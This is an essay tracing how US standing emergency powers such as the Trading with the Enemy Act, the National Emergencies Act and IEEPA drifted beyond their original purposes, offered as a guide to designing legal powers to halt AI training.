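# How standing emergency powers drift from their purpose, and what that predicts for legal powers to stop AI training

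## What standing emergency powers are and how to tell when one has drifted

A standing emergency power is one that a legislature writes into law in advance and an executive can switch on by declaring, or formally finding, that a crisis or threat exists. Most countries have some version of it. At least 172 national constitutions provide for emergency rule, according to *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2024), testimony to a US Senate committee by a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The US Constitution has no separate emergency regime, so American presidents get most of their emergency powers from ordinary statutes, which let them freeze foreign property, call up reservists, waive health care rules or restrict imports. Some standing emergency powers are still tied closely to the crises that produced them, but others have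 stayed in force for decades and come to serve quite different purposes, a change known as function creep, or drift for short.

A stop power over AI training would be a legal power to order a halt to the training or release of an AI model. As with older emergency laws, its designers would have to give an executive enough room to act on a danger nobody can yet describe, without handing over a tool for other purposes. The history of those older laws shows how such attempts have turned out.

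### Granting the power before the crisis

The case for granting emergency powers in advance is that nobody can foresee an emergency in detail, existing law may not fit it, and a legislature may be too slow to change the law in time. Legislators may also not want to permanently weaken principles they follow in normal times. Goitein compares the resulting statutes to an advance medical directive, because they are Congress's best guess about what a president might need when there is no time to ask. The statutes tend to be broad because they are based on a guess.

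*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) recounts that American presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often acted in a crisis without first getting approval. They risked impeachment and personal lawsuits. Congress decided afterwards whether to ratify the action by statute or to indemnify the president, which meant covering his liability. The theory came from John Locke, who described "prerogative" as a discretion to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. Thomas Jefferson added that an officer who breaks the law for the country's sake has a duty to risk the legal consequences.

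Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for emergency powers before using them. Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that let him take control of private property for the war, including the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA). Authorisation in advance became the usual pattern in the twentieth century.

The two arrangements differ most in what happens when legislators do nothing. Legislators used to judge an act after the president had taken it, and he remained exposed unless they acted. Now they authorise acts in advance, without knowing what those acts will be, and the power stays in place if they do nothing. The old arrangement was not necessarily better, because a president who fears ruin may hesitate when he ought to act, and advance authorisation at least binds him to a written text. When Harry Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court rejected the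 idea that a president may do whatever he thinks an emergency requires.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

For several decades no general law governed how presidents declared or ended emergencies. A Senate inquiry in the 1970s found four outdated emergencies still in force, and the U.S. Congress then set out a common procedure in the *National Emergencies Act* (NEA) of 1976. The NEA controls access to crisis powers in other statutes, of which Casey and colleagues count 117, but grants none itself. Some standing emergency powers fall outside the NEA. For example, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds a threat to national security.

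The procedure runs as follows.

1. The president declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Until he does so, the emergency provisions in other laws stay dormant.
2. He names the provisions he means to use. He can do this in the declaration or in later executive orders, so a single declaration can go on gathering powers for years.
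3. Every six months he owes Congress a report on what the emergency has cost. Goitein found that, outside economic sanctions, the executive branch appears to have stopped sending these reports more than twenty years ago.
4. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue. The notice needs no vote, and the Act does not require him to give reasons.
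5. Also every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency.
6. The emergency ends when the president proclaims its end or when Congress terminates it. In 1976 Congress could do that by concurrent resolution, a measure that passes both houses and never goes to the president. Committees had fifteen days to report such a resolution and the full house three more to vote, unless the house decided otherwise.

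An emergency does lapse automatically if the president doesn't renew it. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list that covers declarations through June 2026, shows that an emergency over Russian uranium lapsed in 2013, after a new declaration had replaced it. But renewal has become the norm. The first emergency on the list, which Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was still in force after being renewed in November 2025.

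The six-month review has worked less well. The Congressional Research Service, in *National Emergencies Act* (2025), found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met to review the Iran emergency in two consecutive periods around 1980, under Frank Church, who had earlier led the Senate inquiry. It found no public record of any such meeting for about 25 years after that. Both houses now appear to read the clause as allowing a vote rather than requiring one.

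The Act does not define "emergency". An earlier draft required the president to find that a declaration was essential to defending the Constitution or to the "common defense, safety, or well-being" of the country. A Senate committee removed this wording because it thought the language too broad and feared that it might create a new power to declare emergencies. The committee left the definition to the individual statutes, but most of them do not define the term either. The main exception is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis of most US sanctions, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially abroad. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 other provisions whose only condition is the declaration itself.

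### How Congress lost the power to end an emergency alone

The most important check was the concurrent resolution, which lasted seven years, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* (1983). That case concerned an immigration statute that let the Attorney General suspend a person's deportation and let either house of Congress overrule him. The House of Representatives had overruled his decision to suspend the deportation of a man named Chadha.

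The Court held that this vote was "essentially legislative in purpose and effect" because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Legislation has to pass both houses and then go to the president, who can sign or veto it. The Constitution lists four matters on which one house may act alone (bringing impeachments, trying them, confirming appointments, and approving treaties), and deportation is not among them. The NEA's concurrent resolution had to pass both houses but never went to the president, so it met only the first requirement.

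Justice Byron White, in dissent, counted nearly 200 statutory provisions that the ruling would invalidate, including the NEA's. He argued that presidents had accepted the legislative veto in exchange for broad grants of power. Without it, Congress faced a "Hobson's choice": write laws detailed enough to cover every circumstance, or hand over authority and lose control of it. The majority did not dispute that the veto was useful, but held that the Constitution did not allow it. It also cut the veto clause out of the immigration statute while leaving the Attorney General's power intact. The ruling had much the same effect on emergency powers, removing Congress's veto but leaving the president's powers in place.

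In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The U.S. Code, under *National emergencies*, now provides that an emergency ends when such a resolution is "enacted into law" or when the president proclaims its end. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, whereas the 1976 rule required only 218 and 51. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators.

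Under the 1976 text, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency even if the president disagreed. That makes it hard to accept the argument of Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, that little had changed in practice because a majority of Congress and a president who disagreed would reach the same impasse under either procedure. His argument that Congress needed a valid procedure after *Chadha* was stronger. That 1983 decision had already ended Congress's power to terminate an emergency by simple majority over the president's objection, and the amendment wrote the loss into the statute.

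The Congressional Research Service found that by February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to terminate emergencies, and one had become law. That resolution ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. When President Biden signed it, he had already promised to end the emergency the following month. Congress also voted twice in 2019 to end the border wall emergency but could not override the vetoes.

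Until recently, presidents used these powers with restraint. Of the 79 declarations that Goitein counted up to 2024, 72 served mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreign actors. Nearly all the others followed a sudden event such as a hurricane, an epidemic or an attack, and presidents had never used nearly 70 per cent of the powers that a declaration makes available. Diamond, a lawyer at an environmental law organisation, argues that this restraint has ended, because in the first year of his second term Donald Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA as any recent predecessor had in a whole presidency. That figure is a count of orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency". It leaves out actions by agencies, as Diamond points out, and may include orders that only mention the word. Still, the increase is large, and it happened without any change to the Act's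 procedure.

### Function creep and its five dimensions

The term "function creep" comes from writing about technology and data, where it usually means the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. According to Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, hundreds of publications used the term every year, although nobody had analysed the concept. Koops defines it more strictly as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. The change must therefore be one of kind rather than degree, happen without people noticing, and be open to dispute once somebody points it out.

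Most of this applies to law, but "imperceptibly" fits poorly, because the NEA requires presidents to publish what they do, and the worldwide tariffs of 2025 drew wide attention. For legal powers, drift is better defined as using a power for purposes, targets or periods beyond those it was created for, whether or not anyone notices.

Writers on surveillance disagree about where creep comes from. Bøge and Lauritsen's *Reassembling surveillance creep* contrasts the view that technology spreads by its own logic with the view that creative users find new things to do with it. An essay published by the AI Now Institute calls creep the normal way algorithmic systems operate. The legal version of this disagreement is about whether broad wording or official choice causes drift. For detecting drift, the unused powers in Goitein's count show that broad wording is not enough, because somebody has to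 use the power.

That use can shift along any one of five dimensions without shifting along the others. The examples below draw on the Brennan Center for Justice's list, Casey and colleagues, and Goitein.

| Dimension | Question | Example of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What counts as a crisis? | Under IEEPA, from the seizure of US embassy staff in Iran (1979) to "large and persistent" trade deficits (2025) |
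| Target | Who is hit? | Under IEEPA, from foreign governments to terrorists, hackers and people linked to the International Criminal Court |
| Tool | What does the government do? | Under IEEPA, from blocking property to charging import duties |
| Duration | How long does it last? | The Iran emergency of 1979, in force after 46 years |
| Purpose | What is it for? | The emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Trump used in 2017 against a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots |

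Each comparison needs a starting point, which is sometimes disputed. In 1983 Ronald Reagan used IEEPA to keep export controls running after the ordinary export statute had lapsed. Presidents had used TWEA in the same way, and the legislative history shows that Congress expected IEEPA to fill such a gap, which suggests this use was not drift, even though IEEPA is now known for sanctions. A long emergency isn't necessarily a sign of drift either, since the threat may have lasted just as long. Goitein argues, however, that a lasting threat calls for a new law, and that leaving an emergency open invites unrelated uses. George W. Bush, for example, relied on the 2001 declaration to call up reservists for the Iraq War.

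### Unlawful use, use off purpose, and growth that Congress approved

Complaints about abused emergency powers run together three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes a president goes beyond what the text of the law allows. The Supreme Court held that Trump did so with his IEEPA tariffs, and that Biden did so by using the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt. Courts can stop this, but not quickly: Trump ordered the first IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025, and the order ending them came on 20 February 2026.

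A president can also follow the text of an emergency law while departing from its purpose. Diamond's example is the national energy emergency of January 2025, which rests on a claim that the country produces too little energy. The Trump administration has used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while working to block wind projects that would have added supply. This contrast is evidence of a pretext but doesn't prove one, since a government might honestly believe that the country lacks one kind of power plant and not another. The pretext would also be hard to challenge in court. One of the provisions Trump invoked, a waiver in the Defense Production Act, requires only that a national emergency exist. He had declared one, so a judge arguably has nothing left to test. Diamond wants courts to examine pretexts more closely. Otherwise the remedy is left to Congress,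 which faces the two-thirds rule.

IEEPA sanctions belong to neither group. Their use has spread far beyond where it began, but Congress has repeatedly passed laws directing presidents to use IEEPA against particular targets. Goitein, a critic of the practice, concedes that Congress has "acquiesced in, and arguably ratified" it. That spread is still drift, but where Congress has legislated, the president did not take the power without permission.

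Congress's acquiescence is weaker evidence of its approval than a statute. Since *Chadha*, a simple majority in Congress cannot end an emergency without the president's signature, so an emergency can continue even if most members object to it. But a member can easily introduce a resolution to end one, and until 2023 no member had done so for an IEEPA emergency.

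## The Trading with the Enemy Act, 1917 to 1977

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit the powers presidents had been using under an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 (TWEA). TWEA began as a measure against Germany and its allies, but over sixty years it became a general power over the economy, mostly through changes to one clause, section 5(b). Several times a president stretched the clause and Congress then amended it to cover what he had done. Later presidents often needed no amendment, because they could rely on the broadened wording and an emergency declared years earlier.

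### A wartime clause that outlived the war

TWEA banned trade with the enemy, a term that covered anyone living or doing business in enemy territory, whatever their nationality. It also put enemy property in the United States under an official called the Alien Property Custodian. Section 5(b) extended to dealings with neutral and friendly countries. Its original text, which Casey and colleagues reprint, let the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold, silver and currency, and transfers of credit or ownership to or from any other country, "whether enemy, ally of enemy or otherwise". It excluded credit for transactions carried out wholly inside the United States.

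The limit to wartime is less clear in those words. *Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977), a report by the House Committee on International Relations, describes the section as "explicitly limited by its terms to wartime use". But it also quotes a more guarded Justice Department memorandum, according to which the section did not provide for use in a national emergency, but its terms did not confine it to the First World War or to any fixed period afterwards. The memorandum fits the original wording better, since the clause never mentions a state of war. The limit came from the rest of the Act, which applied only in wartime, and from what legislators expected.

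In March 1921 Congress declared that many wartime laws should be read as though the war had ended, but it expressly excepted TWEA, according to a note on the Act in the U.S. Code. The Justice Department attributes the exception to the large amount of enemy property the Custodian still held. At least one congressman, Nicholas Longworth, also valued the Act as a barrier against German dyes, which threatened the new American chemical industry. Neither reason had much to do with section 5(b), but the section stayed in force because Congress kept the whole Act.

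### The bank holiday of 1933

In the last days of his presidency, with depositors withdrawing money and gold from the banks, Herbert Hoover considered using section 5(b) to stop them. His attorney general, William Mitchell, seriously doubted that this was legal. Casey and colleagues cite an account by Raymond Moley, an adviser to the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt. According to Moley, Mitchell said that Hoover had only a "shoe string" to base an order on, and advised him to issue one only if both administrations agreed that it was necessary and congressional leaders promised to ratify it promptly. Hoover did not issue the order.

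Mitchell had good reason for doubt, because the country was at peace and most of the transactions in question were domestic. A 1918 amendment had allowed the president to regulate the hoarding of gold, but that was a weak basis for closing every bank in the country.

Roosevelt arrived in Washington with rough drafts of two proclamations, one to call Congress into special session and the other to close the banks, according to *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (1974), from the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers. On 6 March 1933 he declared a national emergency and suspended all banking transactions for four days. He cited the Trading with the Enemy Act as his authority, but identified it only as the "Act of October 6, 1917".

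Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Relief Act the same day. The House had no copies of the bill, so the Speaker read from a draft, and members passed it after 38 minutes of debate. *Financial History* magazine (2023) reports that the Senate passed it 73 to 7 that evening and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30. According to the Justice Department, the whole process took eight hours.

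The new law removed both of Mitchell's objections. Section 5(b) now applied in wartime and in "any other period of national emergency declared by the President", and it no longer excluded domestic transactions. It also covered payments by "banking institutions as defined by the President". A separate clause, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996), approved everything Roosevelt had done under section 5(b) since 4 March and anything he might do under it later.

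Congress had good reason to hurry. The banks were shut, and the Act was meant to restore public confidence in them, as Greene explains in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The first banks reopened within days. But haste does not fully explain why the new power had no end date, because Congress limited other emergency laws in the same session. When it let Roosevelt cut veterans' payments and federal salaries, it required him to submit his orders for review, normally sixty days before they took effect. It also set the main part of an emergency railroad law to expire after one year unless extended, and that part lapsed in 1936. The House committee concluded from the debate on the banking bill that members knew a president should not normally hold such powers in peacetime, but Congress did not write that limit into the law.

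### From frozen assets to shop credit

The next use was closer to the Act's original purpose. In April 1940, as Germany overran its neighbours, Roosevelt began freezing occupied countries' assets in the United States so that the occupiers could not force the owners to withdraw them. Congress ratified the first freezing orders in May 1940, and Roosevelt later froze the Axis powers' assets.

In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt ordered the Federal Reserve to restrict consumer credit to hold down inflation. Section 5(b) did not mention consumer credit, but since 1933 it had let the president define "banking institution". Roosevelt now included any "vendor of consumer durable goods" who sold on credit, so a shop that let customers pay for a refrigerator in instalments could be regulated as a bank. The House committee thought this also exceeded the president's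 authority. Congress ratified the order in December 1941, in the First War Powers Act.

That Act also let the president "vest" foreign property, which meant taking permanent ownership of it instead of only freezing it. The power covered property in which any foreign country or foreign national had an interest, whether or not that country was an enemy.

Harold Maier, a law professor who testified to the House committee in 1977, argued that Congress, by repeatedly approving presidential actions after the fact, had turned section 5(b) into "a general grant of legislative authority to the President". The history up to 1941 supports him. In the nineteenth century Congress also judged emergency actions afterwards, but ratifying one did not necessarily give the next president a power to repeat it. In 1933 and 1941 Congress ratified what Roosevelt had done and also left a broader power in law.

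### New uses for old emergencies

On 16 December 1950, during the Korean War, Harry Truman declared a national emergency and used TWEA to impose sanctions on China and North Korea. Later presidents relied on the same declaration for sanctions on Vietnam, Cambodia and Cuba. Each target was a communist government or a country at war with communist forces, so a president could claim some connection to the Cold War danger Truman had described.

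The connection was much weaker in January 1968, when Lyndon Johnson used the Korean emergency, by then seventeen years old, to limit direct investment abroad by American companies. Britain had devalued the pound, and Johnson wanted to improve the US balance of payments, the difference between the money flowing into and out of the country. Section 5(b) did not require the power to be used for purposes related to the emergency that had activated it. Legislation ended the controls in 1974.

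Presidents also kept using the 1933 banking emergency long after it was declared. In the early 1960s, Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy both used it to maintain and change the rules on hoarding and exporting gold.

Section 5(b) also became a substitute for an expired law. The Export Administration Act, which governed exports of strategic goods, was temporary, and Congress let it lapse four times between 1972 and 1976. Each time, Richard Nixon or Gerald Ford kept the export rules in force by executive order. The last gap ran from 30 September 1976 to 22 June 1977. The purpose of the controls hardly changed, since Congress had approved them before and did so again. But relying on section 5(b) weakened the expiry date, which is supposed to make the executive return to Congress and justify a power. Some observers complained that officials had little reason to press for renewal while section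 5(b) was available.

### Nixon's import surcharge

On 15 August 1971 Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on dutiable imports, those on which importers already owed customs duty. Some accounts wrongly describe it as a tariff on all imports. The surcharge lasted until 20 December.

Nixon wanted to force other countries to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar, according to *The Nixon shock after forty years* (Irwin, 2012). *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that observers thought he had Japan and West Germany in mind. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, believed that Nixon saw the surcharge as both an essential negotiating tactic and a way to win public support. In December the main industrial countries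 agreed on new exchange rates, and Nixon removed the surcharge two days later.

The proclamation did not mention TWEA. Casey and colleagues explain that the administration wanted to avoid the embarrassment of using a law with that name against allies, but worded the text so that it could still rely on the Act. When importers sued, government lawyers invoked section 5(b), and an appeals court accepted their argument.

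Nixon ended the surcharge, which he had called temporary, but the declaration behind it stayed in force after the currency dispute was over. Ford cited it in 1976 to continue the export controls. In Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, Congress had explicitly authorized presidents to impose temporary import surcharges for balance-of-payments problems. This made it harder to argue that a president needed TWEA for that purpose.

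### What the Church-Mathias committee found

The Vietnam War and the invasion of Cambodia led senators to ask how much a president could do without Congress. In January 1973 a special committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias began studying how to end Truman's Korean War emergency, which its members believed was the only one in force. They soon found three more: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two declared by Nixon, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) pointed out that most living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

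Nobody had a recent, complete list of the powers these declarations made available. To compile one without reading 86 volumes of statutes, the staff searched the U.S. Code on an Air Force computer system for terms such as "national emergency" and "invasion". Two teams sorted the several thousand results and left out provisions they considered trivial or only remotely relevant.

The committee's 1974 history counted "at least 470" emergency statutes, an inexact number because it depended partly on which ones the staff thought significant. One statute let the president close wire communication stations. Another let him stop publishing his regulations in the Federal Register if an attack threatened and publication was impracticable. Church and Mathias warned that the statutes together gave a president enough authority to rule without normal constitutional processes. They were describing what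 the law permitted, and most of the powers had not been used that way. The final report put much of the blame on Congress, which had granted one power after another without considering their combined effect.

The committee's work led to the NEA of 1976, but Congress exempted section 5(b) from it. The embargoes on Cuba, North Korea and other countries had no other legal basis, so the State Department asked for the exemption until Congress could provide another legal basis for them. Congress told the House committee to study the section and propose a revision.

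### How Congress designed IEEPA

The House committee concluded in 1977 that section 5(b) had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority" over the domestic and international economy. Casey and colleagues sort the criticisms in the committee's report into four groups. The U.S. Congress responded to each that December in *Public Law 95-223* (1977), which restricted section 5(b) to wartime and created IEEPA for other emergencies.

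| Criticism of section 5(b) | Answer in 1977 |
|---|---|
| The president did not have to consult Congress or report to it | He must consult Congress "in every possible instance", report at once on why he is acting, and report again every six months |
| An emergency had no time limit, and Congress could not review or end it | The NEA applies, with its yearly renewal and its concurrent resolution |
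| The law set no limits on the powers or on when he could use them | The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" arising wholly or substantially abroad, and he gets fewer powers |
| His actions were rarely related to the emergency he cited | He may use the powers only against the declared threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration |

Under the fourth answer, the most precise, Johnson could not have used a declaration about Korea to control investment in 1968. He would have had to declare a separate emergency over the balance of payments and explain to Congress why it qualified.

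Congress also left out of IEEPA several powers that section 5(b) still gives a president in wartime. He could freeze foreign property but not take ownership of it, and he could not seize records, regulate gold bullion or regulate purely domestic transactions. IEEPA protected personal communications that transferred nothing of value, and it protected humanitarian donations, though the president could block these if, for example, he found they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency.

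The limits on duration were weaker. Stanley Metzger, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, complained to the House committee that section 5(b) had no fixed life of three or four years. Renewal hearings would have made officials explain how they had used it. He said the controls on China had "rolled on for 25 years" without any organised review. The committee decided against a definite time limit on emergencies because it wanted presidents to have room to respond to the unforeseen. Although the emergency law was permanent, the committee refused to remove the expiry date from the Export Administration Act, the ordinary law on exports, because it thought such important legislation needed periodic review.

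The committee wrote in its report that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief", but the Act does not include this statement. The Act lets the president decide whether a threat is unusual and extraordinary, and Congress's main way to overrule him, the concurrent resolution, lasted only until *Chadha*. The House bill would also have let Congress veto individual regulations, but the Carter administration objected to this power, and the final Act omitted it.

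When Congress wrote IEEPA, it also kept the wording that had supported Nixon's surcharge, including the power to regulate imports, and did not say whether that power covered tariffs. Andreas Lowenfeld, a specialist in international economic law, had told the House committee that he found the appeals court's reasoning "thin" and had recommended changing the language.

### What the reform left alone

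The new rules did not apply to most of the controls that had prompted the reform. Congress let the president continue any use of section 5(b) against a particular country that was in effect on 1 July 1977. This grandfather clause covered the embargoes on Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. It also covered frozen assets, including some from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states that the United States had blocked during the Second World War. The committee moved the cut-off date from 1 June to 1 July so that the clause would not cover the export controls, which by then had their own law again.

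The committee admitted that few if any of these controls addressed a current emergency, so applying the new standard would in effect have ended them. Some members objected to the embargoes on Cuba and Vietnam, but the committee expected that trying to settle those disputes in the same bill would be "difficult and divisive". It therefore chose to improve the rules for future emergencies and left the existing controls for separate legislation.

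To keep a grandfathered control in force, a president had to determine each year that it was in the national interest, but not that an emergency still existed. Presidents were still extending the Cuba controls this way forty years later.

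## IEEPA sanctions: from hostile states to individuals, sectors and worldwide threats

The earliest emergencies under IEEPA each concerned a single country, beginning with Iran. By 2026 presidents were also using the Act against threats with no fixed location and to restrict American investment in certain foreign technologies.

### How a sanction works

Every IEEPA emergency rests on a president's finding of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Fred Bergsten, a Treasury official, praised this test in 1977 because it "emphasizes that such powers should be available only in true emergencies". But as Casey and colleagues point out, the Act does not define "unusual" or "extraordinary".

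The usual sanction is blocking, also called freezing. Owners of blocked property keep title but cannot sell, spend or move it, and nobody under US jurisdiction may deal in it. Courts have read the law to cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", so property can be blocked even if the target of the sanction does not own it.

An order often names its first targets in an annex and lets the Treasury add others. Under Bill Clinton's order of October 1995 against drug traffickers, the Treasury could add foreigners who played a significant role in the trade centred in Colombia. Each new listing could make more people eligible, because the Treasury could also add foreigners who gave material help to traffickers already on the list, and anyone controlled by or acting for a listed person.

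The government can license transactions that a ban would otherwise make illegal. Since 2007, a violation has carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Civil penalties apply even to people who did not know they were breaking the rules.

A president can also use frozen property in negotiations, and the Supreme Court called it a "bargaining chip" in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In January 1981 Iran released its American hostages under agreements that also divided the money Jimmy Carter had frozen. About $5.1 billion repaid loans from American banks, $2.8 billion went back to Iran, $1 billion went into an account to pay other American claims, and $2 billion stayed blocked.

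### From governments to anyone, anywhere

Carter's first order, on 14 November 1979, blocked only the Iranian government's property. Within six months he had also cut off most exports, payments and credit to Iran and banned imports from it. Ronald Reagan declared emergencies over Nicaragua and South Africa in 1985, Libya in 1986 and Panama in 1988. Each of these emergencies arose from a dispute with a particular government.

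On 16 November 1990, George H. W. Bush declared the first emergency over a threat with no fixed location, the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Clinton declared another in January 1995 over terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, and issued an order against drug traffickers that October. These orders identified targets mainly by what they had done.

The 1995 drug order still applied mainly to "foreign persons". In June 2001 George W. Bush issued an order against people who threatened the peace in the western Balkans. It left out the word "foreign", so it could also be applied to American citizens. His much broader order of 23 September 2001, against people who commit, threaten or support terrorism, was not limited to foreigners either.

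The move from countries to individuals had a humanitarian reason. An embargo hurts a whole population, and in the 1990s the United Nations Security Council began aiming its sanctions at political and economic elites instead. Sanctions can therefore name more targets while doing less harm to bystanders. However, Casey and colleagues note that presidents have since gone well beyond elites. The table lists the main later steps, with dates mostly from the Brennan Center for Justice.

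| Declared | Subject of the order | Latest renewal or ending |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Malicious cyber activity | Renewal, March 2026 |
| December 2017 | Serious human rights abuse and corruption | Renewal, December 2025 |
| May 2019 | Foreign adversaries' role in technology supply chains | Renewal, May 2026 |
| June 2020 | The International Criminal Court | Ending, April 2021 |
| August 2023 | American investment in sensitive technologies abroad | Renewal, August 2026 |
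| February 2024 | Foreign access to Americans' bulk personal data | None of its own, because it extends the 2019 emergency |
| February 2025 | The International Criminal Court again | Renewal, January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Venezuelan oil revenue | New |
| January 2026 | The government of Cuba | New |

The investment order declares a threat that "countries of concern" will advance in technologies with military or surveillance uses, but its rules bind American investors. In his renewal notice in the Federal Register (2026), Donald Trump explains that American investment often brings "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. The argument is reasonable, and it satisfies the requirement that the threat have a foreign source. It also shows how weakly that requirement limits the power in a connected economy, where few large transactions lack any foreign interest.

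Some emergencies have started or ended after a change of president. Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court in 2020, Joe Biden ended it, and Trump declared a new one in 2025. In February 2024 Biden declared an emergency over people undermining peace in the West Bank. He renewed it on 14 January 2025, and Trump ended it six days later. In both cases the change of president explains the ending better than any change in the threat.

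The purpose of freezing property has widened too. Presidents gave opposition governments access to frozen money from Panama in 1988 and from Venezuela in 2019. Other orders, according to their titles, are meant to protect foreign money. George W. Bush issued one for Iraq's development fund in 2003, Biden one for the Afghan central bank's property in 2022, and Trump one for Venezuelan oil revenue on 9 January 2026.

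Trump's Cuba order of 29 January 2026 added to the TWEA embargo, which Congress had preserved in 1977, and to a 1996 emergency over the movement of ships. In 2025 Trump had also become the first president to use IEEPA for tariffs (Steil, *What is an “International Emergency,” and Who Gets to Decide?*).

### How many emergencies there are, and why they last

By 15 January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in force. In an updated count, Casey and colleagues found 77 declared and 46 in force on 1 September 2025. The Brennan Center's list, which runs to June 2026, includes two more declarations from January 2026, bringing the total to 79. On that list, 42 IEEPA emergencies were less than a year old or had been renewed in the past year. Another four, from early 2025, have no recorded renewal or ending, so between 42 and 46 were in force, no more than in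 September 2025.

The total number of declarations overstates the change since presidents acted under TWEA, when they used a few old declarations for many unrelated purposes. The 1977 reform required a separate declaration for each threat, so part of the increase is what Congress asked for.

Duration is better evidence of drift. In early 2024 the average IEEPA emergency had lasted nearly nine years. Emergencies declared in the 1980s had lasted four years on average, compared with 11 years for those declared in the 1990s and 15 years for those declared in the 2000s. The last two averages will keep rising because they include emergencies that have not ended. The count also treats some replacement declarations as new emergencies, which lowers the averages.

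Emergencies that did not involve IEEPA were usually much shorter, and six of the nine on record in early 2024 ended within three years. Casey and colleagues suggest that IEEPA emergencies last longer because a president who ends one generally loses the authority to keep property frozen. The Act lets him keep blocking some of it while legal claims are pending, but it is unclear how far this exception extends. He may therefore renew an emergency to keep control of the property even after the original crisis is over. The Iran emergency continued for decades after the hostages were released, and by 2024 it served largely as a legal basis for settling who owned the former Shah's disputed assets.

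An emergency can outlast its sanctions. In May 2014 Barack Obama ended the substantive provisions of the 2003 order on Iraq but left the emergency in place. Trump renewed the emergency in May 2026.

Renewal notices can be formulaic. The emergency over international criminal gangs dates from 2011, and according to the July notice in the Federal Register (2026) the gangs "continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat". The Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026), on technology supply chains, uses almost the same words. Both dangers may well be real, but it is hard to call a threat unusual when presidents have renewed the emergency over it for fifteen years.

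### The export control emergency of 2001

On 17 August 2001 George W. Bush declared an emergency because the Export Administration Act was expiring. This temporary law governed exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress kept letting it lapse, and presidents had filled the gaps with TWEA in the 1970s and with IEEPA from 1983.

The gaps grew longer. The 1983 emergency lasted two months, and the next, which began in 1984, lasted fifteen. Another ran from 1990 to 1993, and one declared in August 1994 lasted more than six years. The sixth emergency of this kind began in 2001 and has never ended.

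Because a lapse in American law is not a threat from abroad, Reagan's order defined the danger as "unrestricted access of foreign parties" to American goods and technology now that the Act had expired. Courts generally accepted this because they believed Congress had approved it, but they did not let presidents revive everything in the old law. In 2005 a federal district court held that an executive order could not restore the export rules' ban on conspiracy, because IEEPA then had no such offence. Congress added one in 2007. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that a president could not use IEEPA to give the court jurisdiction over export cases.

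Congress finally passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. It gave the export rules, which now include the controls on advanced chips, a permanent legal basis and repealed nearly all of the old Act. This would have made the emergency unnecessary, except that Congress kept three sections of the old Act and ordered the president to carry them out using his IEEPA powers. Those sections, 11A, 11B and 11C, are meant to deter the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

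The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) gives those three sections as the reason for renewal. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published another renewal under the same title the following August, 25 years after the emergency was declared.

The emergency has drifted in duration, with little change of purpose. It supports fewer rules than it did in 2001. Congress could have avoided this drift by letting presidents use IEEPA powers without declaring an emergency, as it has in other sanctions laws. The instruction in the 2018 Act doesn't waive the requirement to declare one, so a president who wants to obey that instruction has good reason to renew the emergency every August.

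### What the PATRIOT Act added

Congress left the power to take ownership of foreign property out of IEEPA, but restored part of it in October 2001 through the USA PATRIOT Act, its main response to the attacks of 11 September. When the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked, a president may now confiscate property only from foreign people, organisations or countries that he determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack.

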